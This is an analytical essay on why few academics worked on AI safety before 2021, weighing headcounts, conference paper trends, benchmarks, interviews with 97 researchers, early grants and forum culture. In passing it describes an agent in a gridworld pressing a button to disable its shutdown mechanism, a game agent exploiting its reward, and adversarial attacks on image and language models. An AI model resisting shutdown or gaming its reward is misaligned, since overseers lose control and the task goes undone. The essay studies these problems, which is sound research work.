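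Suppose there are 90,000 academics and, using invented shares, that *c* is 90%, *o* is 2%, *s* is 3% and *l* is 10%. The relevant work is then 0.48% of the total, or 432 researchers, which the discount reduces to 86. A review of the safety community's work in 2019 covered about 110 researchers, so on these numbers academia was contributing nearly as much as the safety community.

The estimate depends heavily on *l* and *d*, and nobody has measured either. If only 1% of work on present systems carries over, the estimate falls from 86 researchers to 9. One reader thought that not knowing about the larger danger might make academic work 10% less useful, but wouldn't have been surprised by 98%. A 10% reduction gives an estimate of 389 researchers, and a 98% reduction gives 9.

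Others objected to the discount more directly. One thought that alignment needs focused attention and that people working on other things would seldom solve its central problems. The critic guessed that the safety community had done about 70% of the work, weighted by value. Leech had listed nine useful academic results from two decades, and the critic pointed out that he also thought two of the community's results from 2019 alone were more significant. Leech replied that the nine were just the ones he had happened to come across. Even by the critic's estimate, everyone else contributed over 40% as much as the community.

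Another reader accepted that academia was doing some relevant work but doubted that it mattered, because one could say the same of almost any cause. Many academics study animals, for example, and animal welfare can still be neglected. This seems right for deciding where to send the next researcher or donation. But Leech's argument is still useful for explaining why academics stayed away. If he is right, many already had suitable skills and worked on problems close to alignment, but didn't go on to work on alignment itself.

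Leech also counted the best-known university safety groups as part of the community, not as academia. He thought perhaps a third of the community's work took place at universities. A third of 110 is about 37 people, not all of them full-time, which fits the estimate of a few dozen.

A headcount can change greatly depending on what counts as AI safety work. A later estimate of how many people were working to prevent an AI catastrophe used three methods. Two relied on lists of known organisations and gave averages of 196 and 267 technical researchers. The third adapted Leech's method to include part of academic computer science and gave 580, with a range from 125 to 1,848. For example, Leech described Stanford's Center for AI Safety as working on many relevant topics without ever mentioning alignment, but McAleese's list includes it as a safety organisation with 20 researchers.

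### Did anything change in 2021?

The count of conference papers is the easiest place to look for a break, because it used the same definition every year:

| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety papers per 1,000 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 3 |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 7 |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 7 |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 10 |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 15 |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 42 |
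| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 61 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 83 |

In 2021, the number of safety papers grew slightly more slowly than the number of accepted papers, although the numbers are so small that the difference could be chance. The big jump came in 2024, when there were almost four times as many safety papers as in 2023.

Under broader definitions of AI safety, the growth started well before 2021. Toner and Acharya found almost no robustness papers in their groups of papers before 2014, slow growth from about 2015 and a rapid rise from about 2017. Interpretability also grew quickly in the second half of the 2010s. They suggest that a 2016 European privacy law may have contributed to this growth in Europe, because some people read it as giving a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

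2021 doesn't stand out in ETO's later figures either. *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, with an especially large rise in 2023. Growth over the period was 312%, or about 33% a year, the same rate as in the earlier count. ETO's newest figures, in *AI safety*, attribute 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 to authors at American organisations. That is 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. Over those years, yearly output grew by 66% in the United States and 365% in China.

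The best evidence for 2021 as a turning point is the headcounts. McAleese found slow growth from 2010 to 2020 and much faster growth afterwards, to about 600 technical researchers in 2025. His list includes 16 organisations founded by the end of 2020 and nine founded in 2021, including the company Anthropic, but only two of those nine were university groups. His method also partly shaped the growth curve. In an earlier version, he assumed that each organisation had grown steadily from zero to its current size, so the timing came from founding dates and not from old staff lists. A list made in 2025 may also leave out early groups that closed.

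The year 2021 is just a convenient cutoff for counting academics, though it may mark a real change for companies and non-profits. An explanation of why so few academics worked on AI safety shouldn't depend on something that happened to universities that year.

Safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole. According to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, all AI research more than doubled between 2017 and 2022, while safety research roughly quadrupled. Safety was still only about 2% of the total in both of ETO's first two counts. Its share in the newest count is probably a little under 3%. That estimate assumes a total of about two million AI articles, because ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts medical AI at nearly 200,000 articles and roughly a tenth of AI research. ETO had also revised its database by then, so some of the rise may not be real. The difference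 in growth is far larger at the three conferences, where accepted papers increased about 4.5 times between 2019 and 2025, and safety papers about 83 times.

Responsible AI, a broader label that also covers fairness, privacy and transparency, had no such jump. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) counted 992 papers on it at leading AI conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, a rise of 28.8%. Accepted papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose by 35% in the same year. The two counts cover different sets of conferences, but responsible AI clearly grew much more slowly than the narrower safety category. Some researchers may have moved from responsible AI to safety, or begun to describe similar work as safety.

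Most of the new conference papers come from outside the old safety community. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 that the team could check did. Academics probably wrote most of the rest, though this check doesn't separate them from company researchers. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers, built by following citations. The database's creator thinks most of the papers aren't substantive, because the researchers were trying to write novel papers that other academics would cite, rather than trying to prevent a catastrophe.

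## Did missing benchmarks keep academics away from safety?

A good benchmark can probably draw researchers to a safety problem, but there is much weaker evidence that missing benchmarks kept academics away before 2021. Research on explaining AI systems grew large without an agreed score, and a set of free safety tests released in 2017 seems to have attracted little work.

### The argument for benchmarks

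Dan Hendrycks, who later ran the Center for AI Safety, did more than most to argue for recruiting ordinary machine learning researchers. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) wrote that researchers recognise that safety matters but often can't tell which problems to prioritise or how to make progress on them. They described a dozen problems researchers could start on and proposed new tests for several.

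Hendrycks explained the strategy in a comment for the Alignment Newsletter, which summarises alignment research. He wanted over a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, and he didn't expect philosophical arguments to persuade them. He planned to attract them with interesting problems and by having work on safer systems "rewarded with prestige". He also thought safer systems would come from many small improvements, which a few devoted people couldn't make quickly enough.

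Benchmarks are one way to award that prestige. In the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, a post drafted in 2022, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argue that anyone who wants to popularise a new subfield has to define its metrics. Once someone turns a vague worry into a task with a score, researchers can see and publish small improvements, and others try to do better. Another advocate added that a score means the same thing in every country, so benchmarks could also give Chinese researchers a professional reason to work on safety.

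Hendrycks and Woodside warn that most attempts to build a benchmark will disappoint. They want a benchmark to produce a single number and to detect an improvement of 1%, which usually takes a few thousand test examples. They also want its makers to publish a trivial baseline and a second method that beats it, to show that progress is possible. One serious fault, such as software that is hard to use, can make the whole project fail. If a benchmark needs six qualities and has an independent 80% chance of each, it has only a 26% chance of having all six.

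### Advice about the future, claims about the past

All this is advice about how to attract researchers. Even if benchmarks do attract them, it doesn't follow that a lack of benchmarks had kept them away.

*Unsolved Problems* says that for many years the field concentrated on getting machine learning to work at all. It doesn't claim that missing benchmarks kept academics away from safety. Hendrycks suggests another obstacle in his newsletter comment. He kept the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, out of the paper because research only about AGI was a "nonstarter" for most academics. A benchmark for dangers specific to AGI might have put them off too.

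In an appendix to the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues rated each problem by how neglected it was and how much progress they expected from a large research effort. They put three problems in the most neglected group: unintended consequences, working out which values an AI system should follow, and using machine learning for cybersecurity. They rated the first two as the hardest to make progress on, possibly because researchers still lacked the right concepts, but thought cybersecurity had plenty of easy gains left.

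These are the authors' rough judgements, but they suggest that a benchmark can be missing because nobody understands the problem well enough to write a good test for it. That lack of understanding would keep researchers away even if they had no careers to worry about. Cybersecurity fits this explanation badly, since the authors thought it was both neglected and ready for work.

### Adversarial examples

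The least neglected problem in the appendix was adversarial robustness, which Hendrycks and colleagues placed among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a program fail. The usual score is easy to state. Let *f* be a program that labels pictures, *x* a test picture and *y* its correct label. A researcher sets a limit, ε, on how far an attacker may change any pixel. The program is robust on that picture if

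*f*(*x* + δ) = *y* for every change δ in which no pixel moves by more than ε

The score is the share of test pictures on which this holds. Researchers could reuse an ordinary photograph benchmark and change only the scoring rule, so they needed no new data.

The largest group of robustness papers that Toner and Acharya found had 4,406 papers and was almost entirely about adversarial examples. A reading list by Carlini (2018), who co-wrote *Unsolved Problems*, linked to more than 1,000 papers by November 2019. That collection had 13,697 entries when its updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*.

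However, the score is hard to measure because nobody can try every possible δ. Researchers usually test a defence against the attacks they know, so a defence that keeps 70% accuracy this month may keep only 10% next month if someone invents a better attack. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on a 2017 NeurIPS contest between attackers and defenders, explains that test data in ordinary machine learning come from the same source as the training data, but a defender doesn't know what an attacker will send. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) says that genuine progress on defences had become hard to identify.

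Measurement has probably become worse since then. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that attacks on language models are less clearly defined and even harder to evaluate than attacks on image classifiers. Yet researchers kept publishing. Waseda's continuation of Carlini's list adds 2,806 papers from the year to September 2026, though a program selects them and may use different criteria than Carlini did. Having a number to report may matter more to researchers than whether it reliably tracks progress.

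Adversarial examples therefore fit the argument for benchmarks, but they had other attractions. The discovery was startling because a tiny change could fool a program that seemed to recognize images well. Companies had reason to fear attackers, and the experiments needed few resources. Toner and Acharya also wonder whether the topic's prestige drew people away from related problems. A simple score may have helped create that prestige, or the surprising discovery may have been enough.

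### A baseline for unfamiliar inputs

A program trained to read handwritten digits always outputs a digit, even when the picture shows something else. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) gave such a program random noise, and its average confidence in its answers was 91%. They wanted a way to detect inputs unlike the training data.

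A classifier gives each category *k* a raw score *z*<sub>k</sub> and then converts these scores into probabilities:

*p*<sub>k</sub> = e<sup>*z*<sub>k</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>*z*<sub>j</sub></sup>

Hendrycks and Gimpel took the program's largest probability and treated a low value as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give a largest probability of 94%, while scores of 2, 1 and 1 give 58%. This can work even if the program is overconfident, as long as its largest probability is higher for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones.

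Their main metric is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher value than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing would score 50% and a perfect detector 100%. These are some of their results:

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Small pictures in ten categories | Pictures of scenes | 95% |
| Handwritten digits | Characters from printed typefaces | 85% |
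| Posts from 15 newsgroups | Posts from five other newsgroups | 75% |
| Newspaper text | Weblogs | 61% |

The baseline worked well enough to be credible and left obvious room for improvement. Hendrycks and Gimpel called the tasks "underexplored", proposed standard tests and metrics, and invited other researchers to beat their results. They built the tests from existing datasets, so others could join in with little effort. They also supplied a second method that beat the baseline on some tasks, much as Hendrycks and Woodside would later recommend.

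Within eight months, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced a competing method called ODIN and reported a large improvement over the baseline, which it already described as the state of the art. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and making evaluation easier. Earlier work on such classifiers had often relied on poor or proprietary datasets. Hendrycks co-wrote the survey, so its assessment isn't independent.

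This is the best case for the argument, because the baseline came first and the competition followed quickly. But the evidence is only a sequence of papers, without a count of how many researchers took up the problem before and after 2016. The survey's title also lists older names for closely related problems, and some of the newcomers may have been working on those already. Researchers could also take part without caring about the dangers of advanced AI. ODIN, for example, was meant to help classifiers cope with unexpected data in everyday use.

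### Explainability without an agreed score

Interpretability, or explainability, is harder to reconcile with the argument. Toner and Acharya's two groups of papers on it contained about as many relevant papers as their main group on adversarial examples.

Researchers had no agreed way to score an explanation. Two methods might highlight different pixels as the reason a program labeled a photograph as a dog. The photograph comes with only a correct label, so there is no correct explanation to compare them against. Papers could report their own measurements, but a high score on one team's measure might mean little to another team.

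The most cited paper in these groups, published by Zeiler and Fergus in 2014, had more than twice as many citations as the next. It offered a way to see what happens deep inside an image classifier. Striking pictures may have given reviewers some of the quick evidence that benchmark scores provide in other areas. People outside the field also wanted this kind of work, and the European privacy law of 2016 may have increased that demand.

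So a safety problem could attract thousands of papers before 2021 without an accepted benchmark. It might have attracted more with one, but the lack of one can't have been an absolute barrier. This weakens the argument that missing benchmarks kept academics away, especially for problems that many people already wanted solved. It weakens the argument less for problems like how to stop an AI system from resisting shutdown, which few people outside the safety community were asking about.

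### Safety tests that few people used

In 2017 a team at DeepMind, an AI lab owned by Google's parent company, released tests for that problem and seven others. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), the paper presenting them, pointed out how much standard datasets such as ImageNet had sped up other research, and said that AI safety still had no comprehensive set of tests.

Each test is a small game on a grid of at most ten by ten squares. The player is a program that learns by trial and error from a numerical reward (reinforcement learning). In most games it loses a point for every step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. The designers also keep a second score, hidden from the program, that reflects what they really want.

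In the shutdown game, the short route to the goal crosses a square where the program has a 50% chance of being stopped until the game ends at step 100. A detour takes it over a button that disables the stopping mechanism. Suppose the short route takes 10 steps and the detour 14 (these lengths are invented). The average rewards are

short route: ½ × (50 − 10) + ½ × (−100) = −30

detour: 50 − 14 = 36

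A program that only maximizes reward will therefore press the button. The hidden score excludes games in which the program is stopped. On that score the short route gets 40 and the detour 36, so a program that does well on it leaves the button alone.

Leike and colleagues tried two standard learning programs. With some tuning, both became good at earning the visible reward, but they did poorly on the hidden scores where those differed from the reward. The researchers expected this, since neither program had any way to infer what the designers wanted.

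The tests were free, they came with baselines, and current methods did badly on them. Researchers have made some use of them. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists them among its field's benchmarks, *Making progress in Trustworthy AI using DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds* (Ghoor and Shock, 2025) surveys "several solutions" to them, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses text versions to test language models. But there was no race like the one over adversarial examples. The website OpenTrain lists the official code with 633 stars (roughly, bookmarks) and no changes since May 2022. Stars are a poor measure of research, and people could have copied the tests into their own software, so these figures show only that interest was probably modest.

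Hendrycks and Woodside's advice suggests some reasons. The games produce many separate scores instead of one, and each hidden score applies only to its own game. Leike and colleagues admitted that finding a general version was mostly an open question. Someone could do well by building in a rule against stepping on buttons, which would teach researchers little about shutdown. Hendrycks added in his newsletter comment that most machine learning researchers work on text and images and don't use reinforcement learning. He thought they could often study the relevant problems better outside gridworlds.

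These explanations are reasonable, but they make the argument harder to test. If benchmarks that attract researchers count as evidence for it, and benchmarks that don't are dismissed as badly designed, nothing could count against it. The word "accepted" creates a similar problem. A benchmark becomes accepted when many researchers use it, so problems with accepted benchmarks attract researchers almost by definition. A fair test has to judge a benchmark by what people could see when it was released, and at that point the gridworlds had several of the recommended qualities.

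### What *Concrete Problems* achieved

A year before the gridworlds, researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities had tried to interest the field by describing safety problems clearly. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, used the example of a robot that cleans an office:

| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it |
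| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out something valuable because it can't ask about every object |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Use habits learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests experiments for several of the problems it describes, such as a game in which a program has to move a block through a room full of vases whose positions change each time. It doesn't supply the game, a fixed scoring rule or any results to beat. It also avoids extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines, on the grounds that they could make the discussion needlessly speculative.

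Other researchers clearly noticed the paper. Hendrycks and Gimpel cited it a few months later to explain why detecting errors matters for safety. The gridworlds covered four of its five problems, leaving out oversight because it was too hard to turn into a grid. The paper was also the second most cited work in Toner and Acharya's group of general writing on AI risk, behind a popular book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. But that group had grown steadily since 2010, with no sudden jump to credit to the paper. Its influence on technical work may show up in other groups.

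*Concrete Problems* also allows a rough comparison of its five problems, since it gave them all the same publicity. Detecting unfamiliar inputs, which is part of distributional shift, soon had a baseline that was easy to run and a growing literature. Side effects had the gridworlds from 2017 and another set of tests, SafeLife, from 2019, but Hendrycks and colleagues still put unintended consequences in their most neglected group in 2021. Evidently, neither naming a problem nor building a test for it was enough to make it popular.

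Amodei and colleagues noted that distributional shift and safe exploration already had a sizeable literature, while side effects and reward hacking had much less. They suggested that the systems of the time were too simple for the latter two problems to come up often. A program that only labels pictures can't cause side effects such as knocking over a vase, and a program may need to be quite sophisticated before it can exploit its reward in a dangerous way. On this view, researchers had neglected these problems because they seldom met them, and a benchmark would have measured a failure that hardly anyone had seen in practice.

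### Which came first

Popular problems also get benchmarks because people are already working on them. A benchmark takes months to build, and its makers want someone to use it. Hendrycks and Woodside themselves observe that researchers are most likely to adopt benchmarks others already use. A simple comparison of problems in 2021 would therefore overstate the influence of benchmarks.

The dates help a little:

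| Problem | When work grew | Shared tests before 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Rapidly from about 2017 | A contest in 2017 and a standard ranking, RobustBench, in 2020 |
| Unfamiliar inputs | After 2016, though without a good count | Standard tasks and a baseline in 2016 |
| Explainability | Rapidly in the second half of the 2010s | No agreed measure |
| Side effects and shutdown | Apparently little | Gridworlds in 2017 and, for side effects, SafeLife in 2019 |

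The boom in work on adversarial examples began three years before RobustBench, so the benchmark can't have caused it. RobustBench was probably a response to the boom, since a crowded field needed a reliable way to compare defences. The simple scoring rule did come before the boom and may have helped to start it. In work on unfamiliar inputs, the benchmark does seem to have come first. But Hendrycks and Gimpel may have chosen the problem because they saw it was ready for progress, in which case others might soon have noticed too.

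The four cases show that a safety problem could attract academics before 2021 without an accepted benchmark, and that a published test wasn't always enough to attract them. They can't settle how large the effect of missing benchmarks was, particularly because people remember these cases for how visibly they succeeded or failed.

A weaker version of the claim is defensible. One advocate of safety benchmarks conceded that a benchmark won't persuade people that a problem matters, and that it helps most when a group of researchers already thinks so but has only anecdotes. Unfamiliar inputs fit that description in 2016, because anyone who used a classifier could see it make confident mistakes. Alignment mostly didn't, since only a few dozen academics worked on it full-time even in 2020. A good alignment benchmark in 2015 would probably have helped those few to publish and train students, which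 might have mattered a great deal over ten years. It probably wouldn't have drawn in most other academics, who had no wish to solve the problem. The shortage of benchmarks soon ended anyway. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, January 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks.

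## What else could explain the shortage of academics?

Academics may have stayed away from AI safety because they hadn't heard of its problems, didn't believe in them, feared ridicule, lacked money or had no systems that failed in the relevant ways. The safety community also did much of its work outside universities. Some evidence supports each explanation, and most of these obstacles would have remained even with good benchmarks.

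### What 97 researchers said

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates found 92 of them through papers submitted to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and the other five through recommendations. About three-quarters worked at least partly in universities, and 38 were doctoral students.

Gates (2022) described the method in a talk at Stanford. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and began with the benefits and risks of AI in general. Gates then argued that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, that this is dangerous, and that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. Gates often debated the answers, and 24 of the 58 people who answered a question about it said they had changed their minds about something.

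The project's website, *Interviews*, describes the 92 as randomly selected, but Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the people contacted replied. The emails offered payment and didn't mention AI safety, so they probably didn't attract people who already cared about it, though they did favour sociable people with time to spare. One person sorted most of the answers into categories, and nobody checked the sorting systematically. Gates also tended to skip the question about working on alignment when someone had rejected the arguments. More researchers had presumably heard of AI safety by 2022 than in 2015.

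Of the interviewees, 76% had heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of alignment. Fifty-five people answered the question about working on alignment. Three were already doing so, and 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. The people who weren't interested gave other reasons:

| Answer | Explanation it fits |
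|---|---|
| I would need an incentive | Career pressure |
| I would need a more specific question | Career pressure, or a problem nobody yet knows how to study |
| I would need to learn more | Not knowing about the problem |
| I have other priorities, interests or skills | Career pressure, disbelief or simple preference |
| I would need to see examples in current systems | Models too weak to show the failures |
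| I'm not at the forefront of this research | Lack of expertise or resources |

Only the wish for an incentive clearly supports the career explanation, and the results don't show how many of the 13 mentioned it. A few other comments suggest that interviewees felt this pressure. Six complained that the field focuses too much on benchmarks or performance, and Gates wrote that an essay on incentives in machine learning "rhymes" with what interviewees sometimes said. But six out of 97 is not many, even if the sorting missed some.

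What people said they needed may also be a poor guide to what was stopping them. Five to six months after the interviews, Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new in their work. Thirteen people had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview, and 11 of them replied, but none were among the 12 who reported doing something new.

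### Not knowing about the problem

Researchers who have never heard of alignment can't be put off by its lack of benchmarks. In 2022, more than half of the interviewees hadn't heard of it, and the share was presumably higher before 2021. Junior researchers, who have the most pressing deadlines and so should be deterred most by a missing benchmark, were somewhat less likely than senior ones to have heard of alignment.

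Some of them would have been receptive. Of the roughly 57 people who hadn't heard of alignment, 30 accepted at some point in the interview that systems might dangerously fail to do what their designers intended. The share was only slightly higher among people who had heard of it.

Knowing about the problem didn't often lead to work on it, though. Among people who answered the question, 36% of those who had heard of alignment were interested in working on it or already did, compared with 27% of those who hadn't. With so few people, that difference could easily be chance. Having heard of alignment is also a weak test of understanding it, since some who recognised the word may not have been able to define it. The follow-up is a slightly better test, because by then everyone had spent most of an hour on the subject. Half said their beliefs had changed, but only 15% had changed anything about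 their work. There was no comparison group, and one conversation is a small intervention, but the result suggests that ignorance was only one of several obstacles.

### Thinking the danger distant or the argument wrong

A 2016 survey gives a better idea of what researchers believed before 2021. Grace and colleagues asked people with papers at NeurIPS or ICML when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 352 answered. In Gates's summary, the median estimate was a 50% chance within about 45 years. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run outcome would be extremely bad, for example human extinction.

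Forty-five years is longer than most careers, so a researcher who held that view could reasonably leave the problem to someone else. The 5% is harder to reconcile with a field in which only a few dozen academics worked full-time on alignment. Respondents may have given the question little thought until someone asked it. Most of the people Gates interviewed hadn't thought about the world 50 years ahead, and Gates suspected they had little incentive to. Or respondents may have taken the danger seriously but thought nobody could do anything useful about it yet.

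Opinions were still divided in 2022. Three-quarters of the interviewees said at some point that humanity would eventually build AI capable of replacing people in all current jobs, but only about a quarter of the whole group expected it within 50 years. At some point in their interviews, 55 people accepted the argument that systems would dangerously fail to do what their designers intended, and 58 rejected it, so at least 18 did both. Some thought researchers would solve the problem in the normal course of development, or that companies would test systems before releasing them. Others said that people's goals conflict too, or that perfect alignment isn't necessary. Seventeen thought deliberate misuse was the bigger danger.

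Disbelief must have kept some people away. Of those who ruled out such advanced AI, only five answered the question about working on alignment, and none was interested. But accepting the argument seemed to make no difference to interest. Among the 50 people who answered both questions, 68% of those who accepted the argument declined to work on alignment, compared with 69% of those who didn't. This comparison probably understates the effect of belief, because Gates asked fewer of the sceptics about working on alignment, and those who were asked were probably the more open-minded ones.

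Disbelief explains the shortage least well among the researchers best placed to help. Of the interviewees who worked on safety or related subjects, such as robustness, privacy and fairness, only 18% never accepted the argument, compared with 57% of those in computer vision. Many in the first group already had relevant skills and agreed that there was a problem, yet only three of all 97 interviewees were working on alignment.

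### Fear of looking foolish

Academics who privately took the danger from AI seriously may have kept quiet. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

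Dan Hendrycks planned for this reaction when he and his colleagues wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They left out the term AGI and mostly only hinted at human extinction or used the phrase "permanent catastrophe". Hendrycks explained in a comment for the Alignment Newsletter that they wanted to avoid needless dismissal, and that he would have enjoyed discussing these dangers at length. His caution shows what a well-informed author expected from readers in 2021, but not how they would have reacted to a blunter paper. Krueger and Saphra, for their part, were describing a general mood from memory.

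Some evidence also points against a strong stigma. Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist, founded a centre for alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. In Gates's sample, people who accepted both arguments tended to be at higher-ranked universities, so the ideas weren't confined to the margins of the field. The analysis tested a great many correlations, however, so this one may be a fluke. The interviewees also spoke in confidence, and stigma mostly affects what people do in public.

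Stigma is hard to separate from disbelief, because an academic who thinks an argument is bad will think less of colleagues who spend their careers on it. Stigma could also affect reviewing, since a reviewer who associates the subject with science fiction is unlikely to think a paper on it matters. A benchmark might have helped by giving authors a reason to publish that didn't require anyone to accept the larger argument.

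### What the first grants bought

Before 2015 academics had no obvious source of money for this work. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, held a conference in Puerto Rico. Elon Musk then gave it $10 million for research, which led to a grant competition. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes these as the first set of grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety. Nearly 300 teams and individuals applied. The institute gave $6.5 million to 37 researchers, including $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety.

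So many applications in a few months suggest that a lack of money had been holding some people back and that stigma didn't stop them from applying. But the competition also covered economics, law and autonomous weapons, so many applicants may have had little interest in alignment.

Two years later, Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviewed the results. The grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, a little over one per project, and the researchers had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. The staff member who reviewed the projects thought four were particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine looked promising and probably wouldn't have happened without the competition. Eight grants had gone to people or groups in the effective altruism movement, who would quite likely have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy had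 not studied the projects in depth and had little confidence in these judgements.

It had also become more worried that some applicants were describing their existing research as safety research without changing it. This counts against the idea that money was the main obstacle, because a grant can more easily change how academics describe their work than what they work on. The lack of benchmarks may have made the relabelling problem worse, since a funder without an agreed measure of progress needs experts to tell a new project from a relabelled one.

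But the competition was a poor test of what generous funding could have done. The average project received about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost. The institute paid out multi-year grants one year at a time, which made it harder to plan new hires. It also advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance. GiveWell reports that some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, perhaps because such a small grant wasn't worth applying for. This may be one reason relatively few of the funded projects involved deep learning.

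The 43 papers may also be evidence against the incentive explanation. If most of them were really about safety, reviewers were willing to accept safety work in 2015 and 2016, even though they had few benchmarks to judge it by. If many were work on other topics relabelled as safety, they show very little about what reviewers would accept.

### Systems too weak to fail

Some interviewees who declined to work on alignment wanted to see the danger in a real system first. That was reasonable, and before 2021 advocates had little to show them. Gates, who thinks the danger is serious, agreed that the systems of early 2022 weren't good enough at reasoning to develop anything like an incentive to avoid being switched off. Gates also sympathised with people who thought it too early to start. Someone who worried about alignment in the 1950s could hardly have made much progress without knowing about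 deep learning.

Even committed researchers found the problems hard to describe before they had capable models to think about. Hendrycks said in the same Alignment Newsletter comment that he needed about a year after GPT-3 to reorient himself, and that *Unsolved Problems* would have been far more confused if he had written it a year earlier.

But simpler systems showed some of the relevant failures. In one case, researchers rewarded a program for the points it scored in a boat-racing game. The program learned to circle in one corner of the course, collecting bonus targets that kept reappearing, instead of finishing the race. Few academics studied such failures, perhaps because they were too easy to dismiss as programming mistakes.

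The timing fits this explanation better than it fits most others. The number of safety papers at the main conferences nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT made capable language models widely familiar. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that trains newcomers to alignment research, rose about twentyfold in three years. But money, benchmarks and access to large models all increased over roughly the same period, so we can't tell from the timing whether better models were the cause.

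### The safety community's own part

People in the safety community also chose to work apart from universities. According to *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a forum post that argues for closer ties, the early community relied on independent researchers and institutes because it thought academia wasn't ready to create the new field. Much of the community published on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. An author has to earn the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, and Transformer notes that a job in alignment research isn't enough.

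In *Publish or perish* (2023), Krueger describes urging non-academic safety researchers to submit their work to machine learning conferences. In his admittedly stylised account, they gave three reasons for not doing so:

- Everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.
- They didn't know how to write machine learning papers.
- They were too busy, and nobody wanted to do it.

Krueger replied that publishing would reach strangers with useful expertise. He suggested that funders insist on it, and wondered whether staying out of journals and conferences also shielded researchers from competition. Several readers disagreed, pointing out that forum posts are free and open to anyone.

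Some of the defence is about speed, since a forum post can get detailed comments within days. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. One reader of *Publish or perish* thought that preparing work for a conference would at least halve the amount of real research on some projects.

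Others thought academic incentives would distort the research itself. A reader of *The role of academia in AI Safety* argued that people who have to publish will study whatever they can with current systems and pick subproblems they can finish quickly, without trying to understand the central difficulty. People often make this complaint about benchmarks, but the reader gave it as a reason to avoid universities altogether. The post's author answered that some distortion would be better than being "unable to measure much progress".

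*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) gives a more careful reason why ordinary reviewing suits alignment badly. Machine learning papers usually report average performance, and 99.9% is an excellent score. An alignment researcher may need to show that a disastrous failure will never happen, so the remaining 0.1% matters most. But Navaie concludes that the field needs more outside checking. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. Only one person read the papers, and because the sample was so small, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%.

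The separation put off some academics who might have joined. One reader of *Publish or perish* had shown forum articles to people in machine learning. Some assumed there was a good reason they had never heard of the author, and others couldn't connect the ideas to code or mathematics well enough to judge them. Krueger has said that unsupported claims on LessWrong led some established academics to think its users were overconfident beginners. So stigma probably encouraged the community to publish separately, which then added to the stigma.

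Publishing safety research on forums instead of at conferences may also have prolonged the shortage of benchmarks. A conference paper gives the next student something to cite and perhaps a method to compare with, but a reviewer may not accept a forum post for either purpose. If each of the roughly 50 people working full-time on technical safety in 2020 had published one extra paper at the three main conferences, the number of safety papers there would have nearly tripled, from 26 to about 76. That would still have been 2% of the papers accepted, and many of the 50 worked on questions that would have been hard to turn into a conference paper.

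### How the causes combine

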